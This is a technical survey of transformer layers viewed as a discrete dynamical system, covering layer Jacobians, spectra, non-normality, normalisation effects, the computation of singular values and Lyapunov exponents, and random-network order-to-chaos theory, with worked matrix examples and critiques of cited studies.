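# Transformer layers as a discrete dynamical system: Jacobian spectra and hidden-state trajectories

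## Treating layers as steps in time

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in current large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of d numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that all have the same form. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into scores for the possible next tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and d = 4,096.

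The vector that represents one token at a given depth is its hidden state. Each layer, or block, changes the hidden state in two stages. The attention sublayer forms weighted averages over the vectors of the tokens in the context and adds the result to the hidden state. The MLP sublayer (a multilayer perceptron, in its simplest form two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them) then computes a further correction from that one token's vector and adds it too. Both additions rely on a skip connection, a path that carries the old vector forward unchanged, so that the sublayer supplies only a difference. The running sum is the residual stream. If f_l stands for everything that block l adds, including the effect of the normalisation steps inside it, then the block as a whole computes

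h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)),  l = 0, 1, …, L − 1.

A transformer's forward pass has the form of a discrete-time dynamical system, in which a rule turns the current state into the next one at each step. Time is measured by l, the number of blocks already passed, so a 32-layer model runs for 32 steps. Treating l as time suggests two ways to study the model. One can differentiate the rule to find how each layer affects a small change in its input, or record the hidden states and examine the path they trace through the layers.

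The view came from work on image classifiers and other residual networks, which have the same skip connections as transformers. In *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, Weinan E (2017) discussed using continuous dynamical systems to model the functions that machine learning needs. In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, Haber and Ruthotto (2017) analysed a residual network as a series of Euler steps through a differential equation. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019) extended this to transformers in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*. They treated tokens as particles and hidden states as the particles' positions. In their account, attention is the interaction between particles, and the MLP moves each particle independently of the others.

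Euler's method, in the form given by *Beyond Finite Layer Neural Networks* (2017), approximates a continuous motion by u(n+1) = u(n) + Δt · f(u(n), t(n)), where Δt is the step size. A transformer block matches this with Δt = 1, the value that *A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers* (2025) also adopts for simplicity. Lu and colleagues obtain the match by defining the interaction term so that the step size times that term equals the attention output, and they treat the MLP the same way. This works for any step size and any weights, so the correspondence gives no reason to think that hidden states follow a smooth curve. They did draw a testable design from it. A more accurate numerical scheme places attention between two half-strength MLP sublayers, and networks built this way beat ordinary transformers of equal parameter count on all the tasks they tried. This result is at most suggestive,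 because the scheme's advantage applies to small steps towards a known solution, and a network trained end to end has neither small steps nor a known solution. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) points out that whether a trained residual network approaches a differential equation as depth grows depends on its initialisation and on the scaling of the added term. The derivatives below need no continuous limit, because the layer-by-layer update is exact as it stands.

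Researchers also use the vocabulary of dynamical systems for other ways in which a language model changes. Farid separates three "clocks". Layer time runs through the stack for a fixed input and fixed weights. Training time counts the optimiser's updates to the weights, which change the map that the layers apply. Generation time counts the tokens that the model produces, each of which joins the context before the whole stack runs again. When researchers describe a repetition loop in generated text as an attractor, they mean generation time, while the "edge of stability" in optimisation concerns training time and the curvature of the loss. The subject here is layer time, and training comes up only where researchers compare the layers of one model at different checkpoints.

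### What the state is

In a dynamical system, the current state determines the next one. A single token's hidden state is not enough to do this, because attention mixes in the vectors of other tokens (only earlier ones, in a model that generates text from left to right). Farid therefore defines the state as the n × d array of all n tokens' vectors, which does determine the next state. The alternative is to follow a single token's vector and treat the rest of the context as an outside influence on it.

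Researchers often work with individual token vectors because the Jacobian of the full hidden state is so large. Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ODE Transformers*, give the example of 1,000 tokens with 768 numbers each, which makes a state of 768,000 dimensions and a Jacobian of about 590 billion entries. They therefore work with pairs of tokens and measure how a change in token i affects token j. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, pass the last token's vector through an isolated copy of the block with no other token present. For Llama, this yields a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of about 17 million entries, small enough to decompose in full. But attention then has only the token itself to act on, so the matrix leaves out whatever the token would have received from its context, as well as any shift in the attention weights. "The Jacobian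 of layer 10" can therefore refer to quite different matrices in different studies.

### A short run under changing rules

Textbook dynamics mostly concerns rules that stay the same, such as a pendulum's law of motion. A standard transformer has separate attention and MLP parameters in each layer, as *Redesigning the Transformer Architecture with Insights from Multi-particle Dynamical Systems* (2021) stresses, so its rule changes at every step. Mathematicians call such a system non-autonomous. (Looped transformers, which do repeat a group of layers, have a later section to themselves.)

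Several familiar concepts from dynamical systems are hard to apply to transformer layers. A fixed point is a state that the map returns unchanged, and for a repeated map it is stable when every eigenvalue of the derivative at that point is smaller than one in magnitude. If f_5 is zero at some hidden state, layer 5 leaves that state unchanged, but layer 6 will in general move it because it applies a different function. Attractors and Lyapunov exponents are defined in the limit of infinitely many steps, an attractor as a set that trajectories approach and a Lyapunov exponent as a growth rate, but a transformer has only between 6 and about 100 steps, by Farid's count.

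A transformer has finitely many layers, so we can measure only finite-time quantities, such as a run of consecutive layers over which the state hardly moves, a distance between two trajectories that shrinks between layer 8 and layer 20, or an average stretching rate over the model's layers. These measurements do not support the conclusions that a theorem about infinite time would, for instance that trajectories would keep converging if the model had more layers. The best-known infinite-time theory describes tokens gathering into clusters and mostly assumes the same weights at every layer. The section on mathematical theory discusses how far it applies.

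Tong and colleagues compared GPT models with versions that share parameters across layers. On the WikiText-103 corpus, the small GPT model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 22.87, against 36.27 with shared parameters. At the medium size, the figures were 23.38 and 32.95. Sharing parameters also reduces the number of free parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting weights vary between layers. They also plotted the eigenvalues of certain attention matrices against depth. In their own model, which generates its weights as a continuous function of depth, the eigenvalues change smoothly by construction, but in ordinary transformers they found no clear pattern. These plots give little support to the idea that a transformer's update rule changes slowly enough from layer to layer to be treated as nearly constant, though they describe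 weight matrices rather than the derivatives of whole layers.

### Small changes and the chain rule

Write F_l(h) = h + f_l(h) for the layer map, and add a small vector ε to the hidden state before block l. To first order the output changes by J_l ε, where J_l is the Jacobian, the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output coordinate i with respect to input coordinate j. The skip connection contributes the identity matrix I, so

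J_l = I + R_l,

with R_l, the residual Jacobian, holding the part due to attention and the MLP.

After the next block the change has become J_(l+1) J_l ε, and so on up the stack. For a model with layers numbered 0 to 31, the chain rule gives the cumulative Jacobian

P_l = J_31 J_30 ⋯ J_(l+1) J_l,

with the latest layer on the left because it acts last. If one multiplies out just two factors, (I + R_1)(I + R_0) = I + R_1 + R_0 + R_1 R_0. A perturbation can bypass both blocks, pass through either one, or pass through both in turn, and with 32 layers there are 2³² such terms.

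Each Jacobian in the product is evaluated at the hidden state that a particular input reaches at that depth, so a different sentence gives different matrices and a different product. The product describes only displacements small enough for the linear approximation to hold. J_l acts on differences between nearby trajectories, and multiplying h(l) by J_l does not in general produce h(l+1). So if a Jacobian rotates its inputs, neighbouring hidden states turn around each other as they pass through the layer, but the path of the hidden state itself may still be straight.

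### Eigenvalues, singular values and non-normality

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the factor. A real matrix can have complex eigenvalues, which come in conjugate pairs. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix turns vectors while stretching or shrinking them. Every matrix also has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the stretching factors along them. Unlike an eigenvector, one of these input directions can be mapped to any direction.

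If a matrix is normal, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A matrix J is normal if it commutes with its transpose, J Jᵀ = Jᵀ J, or equivalently if it has a complete set of orthogonal eigenvectors, which may be complex. Symmetric matrices are normal. Rotations are too, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse, and every invertible matrix commutes with its inverse. For example, a quarter turn of the plane, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), has eigenvalues i and −i, which both have absolute value one, and both its singular values are one.

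A matrix whose eigenvalues are all below one in magnitude can still lengthen a vector before shrinking it. For example, the matrix A with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but its singular values are about 10.02 and 0.025, and it sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0.5). Repeatedly applying A to (0, 1) gives vectors of length about 10, 10, 7.5, 5 and 3.1. The length first falls below one at the eighth application, then shrinks towards zero, as expected from the eigenvalues. This transient growth is characteristic of non-normal matrices. Eigenvalues describe behaviour after many repetitions, and a forward pass may well have too few layers to reach that stage.

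Non-normality also affects the choice of state. If the second coordinate of A represents an earlier token and the first a later one, with a single number for each, then the 10 in the corner measures how strongly the earlier token influences the later one, but it does not affect the eigenvalues. The same holds at full scale. In a left-to-right model, later tokens do not influence earlier ones, so the Jacobian of the whole context is block triangular and its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks. Whatever attention moves from one token to another therefore affects the singular values but not the eigenvalues, both in a single layer and in the product of many.

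When the layers differ, eigenvalues are an even worse guide to growth. Let B have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and let C have rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice gives zero. But B sends (0, 1) to (2, 0), and C sends (2, 0) to (0, 4), so the product CB has an eigenvalue of 4. A 32-layer stack that alternates the two, starting with B, multiplies (0, 1) by 4¹⁶, which is over four billion.

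The problem remains when a skip connection adds the identity to each layer, as in a transformer. Both eigenvalues of I + B equal one, as do both eigenvalues of I + C, so every 32-layer stack of these matrices has the same layer-by-layer list of eigenvalues. If all 32 layers are I + B, the stack stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 64. If I + B and I + C alternate, the product of each pair has an eigenvalue of 5.83, and the stack stretches one direction by a factor of nearly two trillion.

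Haber and Ruthotto guard against this in their stability criterion by requiring that the weights change slowly enough with depth. Under that condition, the differential equation behind their network is stable if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian has a positive real part. For the discrete network with step size h, they also require |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of the added term's Jacobian. They illustrate the criterion with networks of ten identical layers, two coordinates and h = 0.1. Weights with both eigenvalues at 2 drive the states apart, weights with both at −2 draw them towards the origin, and the quarter turn above moves them in a circle. They describe this last case as preserving distances, which is true of the continuous equation. The discrete step, however, multiplies lengths near the origin by √1.01 per layer, and the resulting growth of about 5% over ten layers is hardly visible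 in a plot. With a step size of one, as in a transformer, the factor per layer would be √2 and lengths would grow 32-fold over ten layers. The matrix I + R for that quarter turn is still normal, a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a stretch, so the growth comes from the step size, not from non-normality.

### The summary numbers

A model with 32 layers and d = 4,096 yields over 130,000 singular values for a single token, which researchers summarize in a few scores. The definitions here follow the methods appendix of Fernando and Guitchounts unless otherwise noted.

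The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It measures how unevenly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and one near-zero singular value among thousands is enough to make it huge.

Effective rank is less sensitive to a single very small singular value. It is the exponential of an entropy, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the squared singular value σ_i² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is m. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 has an effective rank of about 20 under this definition, but about 88 if the singular values are not squared, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition. Some papers use the participation ratio, (Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴, or the stable rank, Σσ_i² divided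 by the largest σ_i², for the same purpose. These give lower counts, about 4 and 2 in this example.

For non-normality there is the Henrici departure,

δ(J) = √(‖J‖² − Σ|λ_i|²) / ‖J‖,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The formula has a concrete meaning. In a suitable orthonormal basis (complex if need be) every square matrix becomes upper triangular, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal; this is its Schur form. The numerator is the size of what stands above the diagonal. The matrix A is already in this form, with the 10 above the diagonal, and scores 0.998.

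Self-alignment measures the overlap between the k input directions that J stretches most and the k output directions to which it sends them. With these directions as the columns of V and U, respectively, the score is ‖VᵀU‖²/k. It is 1 when the two sets span the same subspace and about k/d when they are unrelated, which is 0.016 for the k = 64 and d = 4,096 that Fernando and Guitchounts use. Forward alignment applies the same formula to the output directions of one layer and the input directions of the next. For k = 1, it is 1 when C follows B and 0 when B follows B, which explains the difference between four-billion-fold growth and no growth.

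| Matrix (rows) | Eigenvalues | Singular values | Condition number | Effective rank | Henrici departure | Self-alignment, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.5, 10), (0, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 10.02, 0.025 | 402 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.01 |
| B: (0, 2), (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I + B: (1, 2), (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 2.41, 0.41 | 5.8 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Quarter turn: (0, −1), (1, 0) | i, −i | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

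A normal matrix is guaranteed a self-alignment of 1 only if there is a gap between its k-th singular value and the next one. Fernando and Guitchounts give 1 for any normal matrix, but the quarter turn in the last row is normal and scores 0. In a pure rotation all singular values are equal, so the score depends on the angle and on which directions the software lists first. Conversely, a four-dimensional matrix that turns one plane by 90 degrees while doubling it, and halves everything in the perpendicular plane, has a self-alignment of 1 at k = 2 despite the rotation. The score is therefore not a reliable test for rotation, although Fernando and Guitchounts call layers with low self-alignment "rotators". The Henrici departure is zero for a true rotation, so a layer with low self-alignment and a high Henrici departure is doing something closer to A, which maps input along one direction to output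 along another.

The skip connection affects both scores. If R has rows (0, 0.1) and (0, 0), its Henrici departure is 1, the maximum, while that of J = I + R is 0.07. Adding the identity doesn't change the part above the diagonal, but it increases the norm that the departure is divided by. A layer whose sublayers contribute little will therefore look almost normal whatever those sublayers do, so careful studies report both J and R.

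The finite-time Lyapunov exponent, finally, belongs to a product of layers. Over K layers starting at l it is

Λ = (1/K) ln σ_max(J_(l+K−1) ⋯ J_l),

where σ_max is the largest singular value; Farid gives the same formula for a general map. A positive value means that the most sensitive perturbation grows over those K layers, on average by a factor of e to the power Λ per layer. At Λ = 0.5, a change of size 0.001 would reach size one after about 14 layers, if the linear approximation lasted that long. The result depends on K, sometimes down to its sign. For a stack made of copies of A the exponent is +0.10 over 6 layers, −0.49 over 32 and −0.62 over 100, while the infinite-time exponent, the logarithm of the eigenvalue, is −0.69.

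## How the Jacobian of a layer is derived and computed

Most current language models use pre-norm sublayers, which normalise the hidden state before attention or the MLP acts on it. If n stands for the normalisation and S for the attention or MLP function that follows, the sublayer turns h into h + S(n(h)). By the chain rule its residual Jacobian is

R = S′(n(h)) n′(h),

where the primes denote matrices of derivatives. The factor n′(h) has the same form in both sublayers, and two properties of R follow from it whatever the weights of S are.

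### What the normalisation does to R

The usual choice is RMSNorm. It divides h by its root mean square, rms(h) = |h|/√d, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so that n(h) = diag(g) h / rms(h). A small change in h has a component along h and a component perpendicular to it. The component along h alters only the length of h, and the division cancels that. The perpendicular component passes through, scaled by 1/rms(h) and then by the gain:

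n′(h) = diag(g)/rms(h) · (I − hhᵀ/|h|²).

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) gives this formula for a gain of 1, and *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) includes the gain. The second paper divides by |h| instead of rms(h), so the same layer has a gain √d times larger in its notation. For h = (3, 4) and gains of 1, rms(h) is 3.54. The singular values of n′(h) are then 0.28 and 0, and n′(h) maps (3, 4) to zero.

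Doubling h leaves n(h) and S′(n(h)) unchanged but halves n′(h), so R shrinks as 1/|h| along a fixed direction. Hidden states tend to grow with depth (see the section on observed paths), so a late layer's Jacobian can be close to the identity, and score as nearly normal, only because the layer's input has a large norm.

Because n′(h)h = 0, we also have Rh = 0 and (I + R)h = h, so the current hidden state is an eigenvector of the sublayer's Jacobian with eigenvalue 1. For attention over 1,000 tokens there are 1,000 such directions, since lengthening any one token's vector does not change what the sublayer computes. LayerNorm, an older normalisation that first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, has the same property and also ignores any constant added to all coordinates.

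This analysis omits the small constant ε that implementations add to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. When ε is included, n′(h)h equals n(h) times ε/(rms(h)² + ε) instead of zero. For ε = 10⁻⁵, that factor is about 0.001% when rms(h) is 1 but 9% when rms(h) is 0.01, so the approximation n′(h)h = 0 is least accurate where hidden states are small.

Nor does it carry over from a sublayer to a whole block. Let a be the vector that attention adds, so that the MLP sublayer starts from h + a. Its residual Jacobian R_mlp sends h + a to zero, not h, and the block as a whole gives

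J h = (I + R_mlp)(I + R_att) h = h − R_mlp a.

The hidden state is thus only approximately an eigenvector of the block, and the approximation is good when R_mlp a is small compared with h.

In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) overlook this when they try to explain why hidden states follow regular paths. They replace the layer's update with h(l+1) = (I + R)h(l). But they define the block as pre-norm, and for a pre-norm sublayer this equation implies that the hidden state does not move. Their explanation depends on this replacement, though their Jacobian measurements do not. Constructing a matrix that maps a layer's input to its output requires a different method, such as the "detached" Jacobian of *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), which holds the nonlinear factors fixed and is covered in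 the section on measured products.

### Norms in other places

The OLMo models appear to normalise the sublayer's output instead of its input, which makes the update h + n(S(h)) and the residual Jacobian R = n′(S(h)) S′(h). Normalisation then divides the Jacobian by the size of the sublayer's raw output instead of the size of h. Rh may also be nonzero, because lengthening h can change the direction of S(h).

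Both properties hold again if S is homogeneous, meaning that scaling h by c multiplies S(h) by some fixed power of c. S′(h)h is then a multiple of S(h), which n′ maps to zero. Attention over a single token is linear and therefore homogeneous, but the MLPs in current use are not homogeneous. So for a model of this kind, growth of the hidden state is not enough to explain a Jacobian close to the identity. A block that normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer keeps both properties.

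Tomihari and Karakida study a third placement of the normalisation, after the skip connection adds the old state back, so it also rescales the identity term in the Jacobian. If every token's vector has length at least r just before normalisation, the largest singular value of the step's Jacobian is at most (γ/r)(1 + η‖M‖), where γ is the largest gain, η is the step size and ‖M‖ is the largest singular value of the attention Jacobian. A long state therefore damps every perturbation, whereas the skip connection in a pre-norm model passes perturbations on at full size regardless of the state's length. Their models repeat one attention layer and have no causal mask, positional encoding or MLP, so the bound does not transfer to the language models in later sections.

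### The MLP term and the attention term

Llama and many similar models use an MLP with a gate:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

Here ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is a smooth function close to zero for very negative t and close to t for large positive t. The product rule gives

MLP′(x) = W_down [diag(s) W_up + diag(r) W_gate],

with s = SiLU(W_gate x) and r = (W_up x) ⊙ SiLU′(W_gate x). The three weight matrices are the same for every input. Only the two diagonal matrices change, and they set how strongly each inner unit takes part. Multiplying by n′ on the right gives R_mlp. Jaca and colleagues report singular values for MLP′ alone, and a value above 1 there does not mean that the sublayer's R exceeds 1, since n′ may shrink the perturbation first.

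In one attention head, token i receives a weighted average of value vectors, v_j = W_V x_j, from the tokens j that it can see. The weights a_ij come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores z_ij into positive numbers that sum to one. Each score is the inner product of a query vector computed from token i and a key vector computed from token j, divided by a constant. A small change in the inputs alters the average in two ways:

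change = Σ_j a_ij δv_j + Σ_j a_ij (v_j − v̄_i) δz_ij,

where v̄_i is the current average. An output matrix W_O then maps the result back to d dimensions, and the sublayer adds up all its heads. The left-hand sum is the path through the values, with the attention pattern held fixed. The right-hand sum is the path through the attention weights, and it has the form of a covariance between the changes in score and the value vectors. It vanishes if all scores shift equally, if all the values are the same, or if one token has all the weight. With two tokens at weight 0.5 each, the softmax has a derivative with largest singular value 0.5, which is the highest possible. At weights of 0.99 and 0.01 it has fallen to 0.02.

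Whether the path through the attention weights matters in practice depends on how concentrated attention is. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, Jaca and colleagues found that the entropy of the attention weights varies between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum across heads and layers. Attention is therefore far from concentrated on a single token, so a Jacobian that omits this path leaves out a non-negligible term.

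They also argue that the value path cannot amplify a perturbation by more than the norm of its weight matrices, because an average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them. This bound holds for each output token separately but not for the context as a whole. If 1,000 tokens all put their full attention weight on the first token, a change in that token's value appears in all 1,000 outputs, and the total length of the change grows by a factor of √1000, about 32. Jaca and colleagues observe that the largest singular value for the whole context grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. They attribute this to the path through the attention weights, but the value path alone could produce the same growth.

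### Whole context, one token in context, or one token alone

For n tokens, the full Jacobian has n² blocks of size d × d, one for each pair of input and output tokens. Causal masking makes nearly half of them zero. Aubry and colleagues compute individual blocks, without the skip connection, to compare a token's effect on itself with its effect on later tokens. The block for a token's effect on itself describes how its output changes with its input while the other tokens stay fixed. This block includes both attention paths, because the token's query and key still affect its attention scores.

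When Fernando and Guitchounts pass a token through the block alone, its input vector still comes from a normal forward pass over the text, and only the derivative ignores the context. A softmax over a single score always returns 1, so the Jacobian has no term from the attention weights and no cross-token blocks. Fernando and Guitchounts place the token at position 0 and note that the positional rotations of the query and key cancel, though the score has no effect with one token anyway.

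The single-token matrix also overstates the contribution of a token's own value. In context, each head weights that value by a_ii, the attention the token gives itself, whereas in isolation the weight is 1. If a_ii is 0.05, the head's value path is twenty times stronger in the single-token matrix than in context. The MLP term changes too, because the isolated attention sublayer adds a different vector, and the MLP then receives a state that the model did not reach on that text. The effect on the spectrum has to be measured. It probably varies by layer and is largest where attention moves the most information between tokens.

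| Choice | Attention terms in the matrix | Size in float32, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole context of 1,000 tokens | both paths, all pairs of tokens | 67 TB |
| One token, context fixed | both paths, own value weighted by a_ii | 67 MB |
| One token alone | value path only, weight 1 | 67 MB |

Leaving out the blocks that causality sets to zero would cut the whole-context figure to about 34 TB, still too much to decompose.

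### One matrix per input, or the mean

Every input gives a different Jacobian, so a study has to either summarise many spectra or average the matrices and take one spectrum. Fernando and Guitchounts did both, using 1,000 matrices per layer. They calculated singular values and the resulting condition numbers from each matrix separately, and eigenvalues and self-alignment from the mean matrix.

The mean of a set of matrices can have different eigenvalues and a different Henrici departure from every matrix in the set. The matrices B and C from the previous section have only zero eigenvalues and a departure of 1, but their mean, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), is symmetric, with eigenvalues 1 and −1 and a departure of 0. The product of two layers' mean Jacobians can also differ from the mean of the products. Suppose the Jacobian is B in two successive layers for one input and C in both layers for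 another. The product is zero for each input, but the product of the two layers' means is the identity.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, in any dimension, where the mean of many sample matrices has a flat spectrum that no sample has. The samples all have the same exponentially decaying singular values and the same sets of input and output directions, but each assigns the values to the directions in a random order. As samples accumulate, the average value for every direction approaches the same number.

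They also looked for the effect in four open models, from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen3-14B. For each model they computed 768 exact Jacobians, at 8 positions in each of 96 texts that ranged from Wikipedia in six languages to recipes and contract clauses. To show visually that the mean Jacobian differs from the individual ones, they projected the logarithms of the top 100 singular values of each, including the mean, onto two dimensions. These Jacobians run from the middle layer to the last and from one token to the next, so a perturbation has to pass through attention at least once and no skip connection carries it directly. A single layer's Jacobian for one token, by contrast, contains the same identity matrix in every sample, which averaging leaves unchanged.

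That common identity also introduces a bias. The parts of R that differ between inputs partly cancel in the mean. If they were entirely unrelated, averaging 1,000 of them would reduce their size about 32-fold while leaving I unchanged. The mean Jacobian therefore looks closer to the identity, and so closer to normal, than the layer's Jacobian is on any actual input. Its eigenvalues can be treated as typical of the layer only after checking how much the individual Jacobians vary around the mean.

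Averaging Jacobians over contexts can be useful when the aim is to find what all contexts share. *U-Space* (2026) does so on the grounds that a prompt-specific Jacobian mixes general structure with the particular context. It cites a finding that a mean over just ten prompts beats established methods of translating hidden states into words. Ostrow and colleagues show precisely which directions such a mean favours. Leaving aside their further average over later token positions, the length of J̄v, where J̄ is the mean, equals the average length of Jv over contexts multiplied by a coherence between 0 and 1, which is high when different contexts send v to similar outputs. A direction therefore nearly vanishes from the mean if every context amplifies it strongly but towards a different output. This helps a tool find shared directions, but it makes the mean understate how much a layer stretches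 its input.

### Computing spectra with and without the matrix

Deep-learning software can differentiate a layer in two directions. A Jacobian-vector product carries a perturbation v forward together with the hidden state and returns Jv. It uses no finite step, so it has no step-size error. A vector-Jacobian product runs backwards, as in training, and returns Jᵀu. Each takes about as much computation as a few passes through the layer, and neither requires storing J. Forward products with the unit vectors give the columns of J, and backward products give its rows. For a hidden state of dimension 4,096, either method therefore takes 4,096 products to compute all of J for one token.

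Storing all 1,000 matrices for each of Llama's 32 layers would take about 2.1 TB, while a running mean needs only one matrix per layer. Computing all the singular values of a d × d matrix then takes on the order of d³ operations. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers in 16-bit floating point are about 0.0005 apart, and Jaca and colleagues found that their smallest finite perturbations hit a numerical floor of about that size. Fernando and Guitchounts, like Ostrow and colleagues, compute their Jacobians in float32.

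The Jacobian for the whole context is too large to store, but power iteration can still find its largest singular value. It starts from a random vector v, computes Jv and then JᵀJv, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along the i-th singular direction by σ_i² before rescaling, so the leading direction comes to dominate and the length of Jv approaches σ_max from below. For 1,000 tokens, v occupies only 16 MB. Jaca and colleagues use 50 rounds. If the second singular value is 90% of the largest, 50 rounds shrink its component relative to the leading one by a factor of nearly 40,000; at 99%, the factor is only 2.7. The estimate of σ_max can still be good in that case, because directions with nearly equal singular values give nearly equal lengths of Jv, but v is then a mixture of those directions.

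Estimating an average over directions takes even less computation. For random v of length one, the mean of |Jv|² equals the sum of J's squared entries divided by d, and a modest number of forward products is enough to estimate it. Jaca and colleagues compute this quantity for the MLP and call it the average stretching factor, though it is an average of squared factors. They also approximate it without differentiation, using the norms of the three weight matrices and the mean squares of s and r. The approximation follows the exact value across the layers, with its main error in the second and third.

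The product of many Jacobians is hard to compute accurately. If the two leading directions grow at exponential rates that differ by 0.5 per layer, their sizes differ by a factor of about nine million after 32 layers. This is near the limit of what float32 can resolve, and smaller singular values are lost to rounding error. Fernando and Guitchounts build the product one layer at a time and keep only the 512 largest singular values at each stage, so the effective rank of a truncated product cannot exceed 512.

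The standard remedy in dynamical systems is repeated QR decomposition. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) describes it for recurrent networks. Each step multiplies a matrix Q of perpendicular unit columns by that step's Jacobian, then factors the result into a new Q and an upper triangular matrix. The diagonal entries of the triangular matrix measure how much each column has stretched perpendicular to the columns before it. For each diagonal position, summing the logarithms of the entries over all steps and dividing by the number of steps gives an estimate of one Lyapunov exponent. The method works because the product of the first m diagonal entries is the growth factor of an m-dimensional volume, and the long-run rate of that growth is the sum of the m largest exponents. The factorisation takes the most computation, so Vogt and colleagues suggest doing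 it only every few steps.

They ran 100 steps, by which point the estimates had almost stopped changing, and they recommend a warm-up period before counting begins. A 32-layer transformer has too few layers for a warm-up, so the choice of the first Q can determine the result. For a stack of copies of the matrix A from the previous section, starting from the identity gives −0.69 for both exponents at every depth and misses the transient growth. Starting from the identity with its columns in reverse order gives a leading exponent that agrees with the finite-time values in that section. Power iteration on the whole stack avoids the problem. It alternates forward and backward products through all the layers and converges to the largest singular value of the full product, with the full context included.

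## Mathematical theory: random weights and idealised attention

When the weights follow a simple rule, theory can predict how hidden states change with depth without measuring a model. Some studies assume that every layer has independent random weights, as at the start of training. Others keep only attention, usually with identity matrices as its weights, and treat the tokens as particles on a sphere. Both approaches predict that attention makes tokens more alike with depth. Trained models match this prediction in some cases but clearly depart from it in others.

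### Nearby inputs in a random network

The simplest case is a fully connected network with neither attention nor skip connections. Each layer computes

z_i(l+1) = Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j(l)) + b_i

from N numbers z_j(l), where φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. The weights W_ij are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases b_i have variance σ_b². In a very wide network the numbers in one layer behave like samples from a Gaussian whose variance v changes with depth according to

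v(l+1) = σ_w² E[φ(√v(l) G)²] + σ_b².

Here G is a standard Gaussian variable and E denotes the average over it. With tanh, v settles at a fixed value v*.

Now shift the input of a layer by a small vector δ. Output i shifts by Σ_j W_ij φ′(z_j) δ_j. On squaring this sum, the cross terms average to zero because the weights are independent, and adding up the N outputs gives

E|δ(l+1)|² = σ_w² Σ_j φ′(z_j)² δ_j² ≈ χ |δ(l)|²,  with χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√v* G)²].

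The multiplier χ is therefore the average squared singular value of the layer's Jacobian. Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, found an ordered phase (χ < 1), in which nearby inputs converge, and a chaotic phase (χ > 1), in which they separate. With tanh, σ_w = 1 and σ_b² = 0.5, v* is 0.87 and χ is 0.49, so ten layers reduce the distance between two nearby inputs to about 3% of its initial value. With σ_w = 2 and no biases, v* is 2.12 and χ is 1.36, so ten layers increase the distance nearly fivefold. Since χ applies to squared distances, distances grow at a rate of ½ ln χ per layer. Farid gives the Lyapunov exponent as ln χ, which is the rate for squared distances.

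Chaos in this sense does not make the hidden states grow without bound. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) distinguishes the multiplier for a sideways shift, which is χ, from the multiplier for a change in v. In the chaotic example above, the multiplier for v is 0.33, so the size of the state is stable even though its direction is sensitive to the input. The paper states that both multipliers equal one at any stable fixed point, but the example shows that this is not true in general. Both do equal one for tanh without biases at σ_w = 1, where order turns into chaos.

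Training sends gradients backwards through the transposes of the same Jacobians, so in these networks χ also determines whether gradients vanish or explode. A squared distance changes by a factor of e over 1/|ln χ| layers, which is 1.4 layers at χ = 0.49 and about 100 at χ = 0.99. In *Deep information propagation*, Schoenholz and colleagues (2016) showed that this depth diverges at the transition, so very deep networks can train only near it. Lesser and Chowdhury tested a related transition by training networks in which each neuron was randomly assigned either tanh or Swish (another name for SiLU). Test performance on the image datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST peaked near the mixture their theory had identified.

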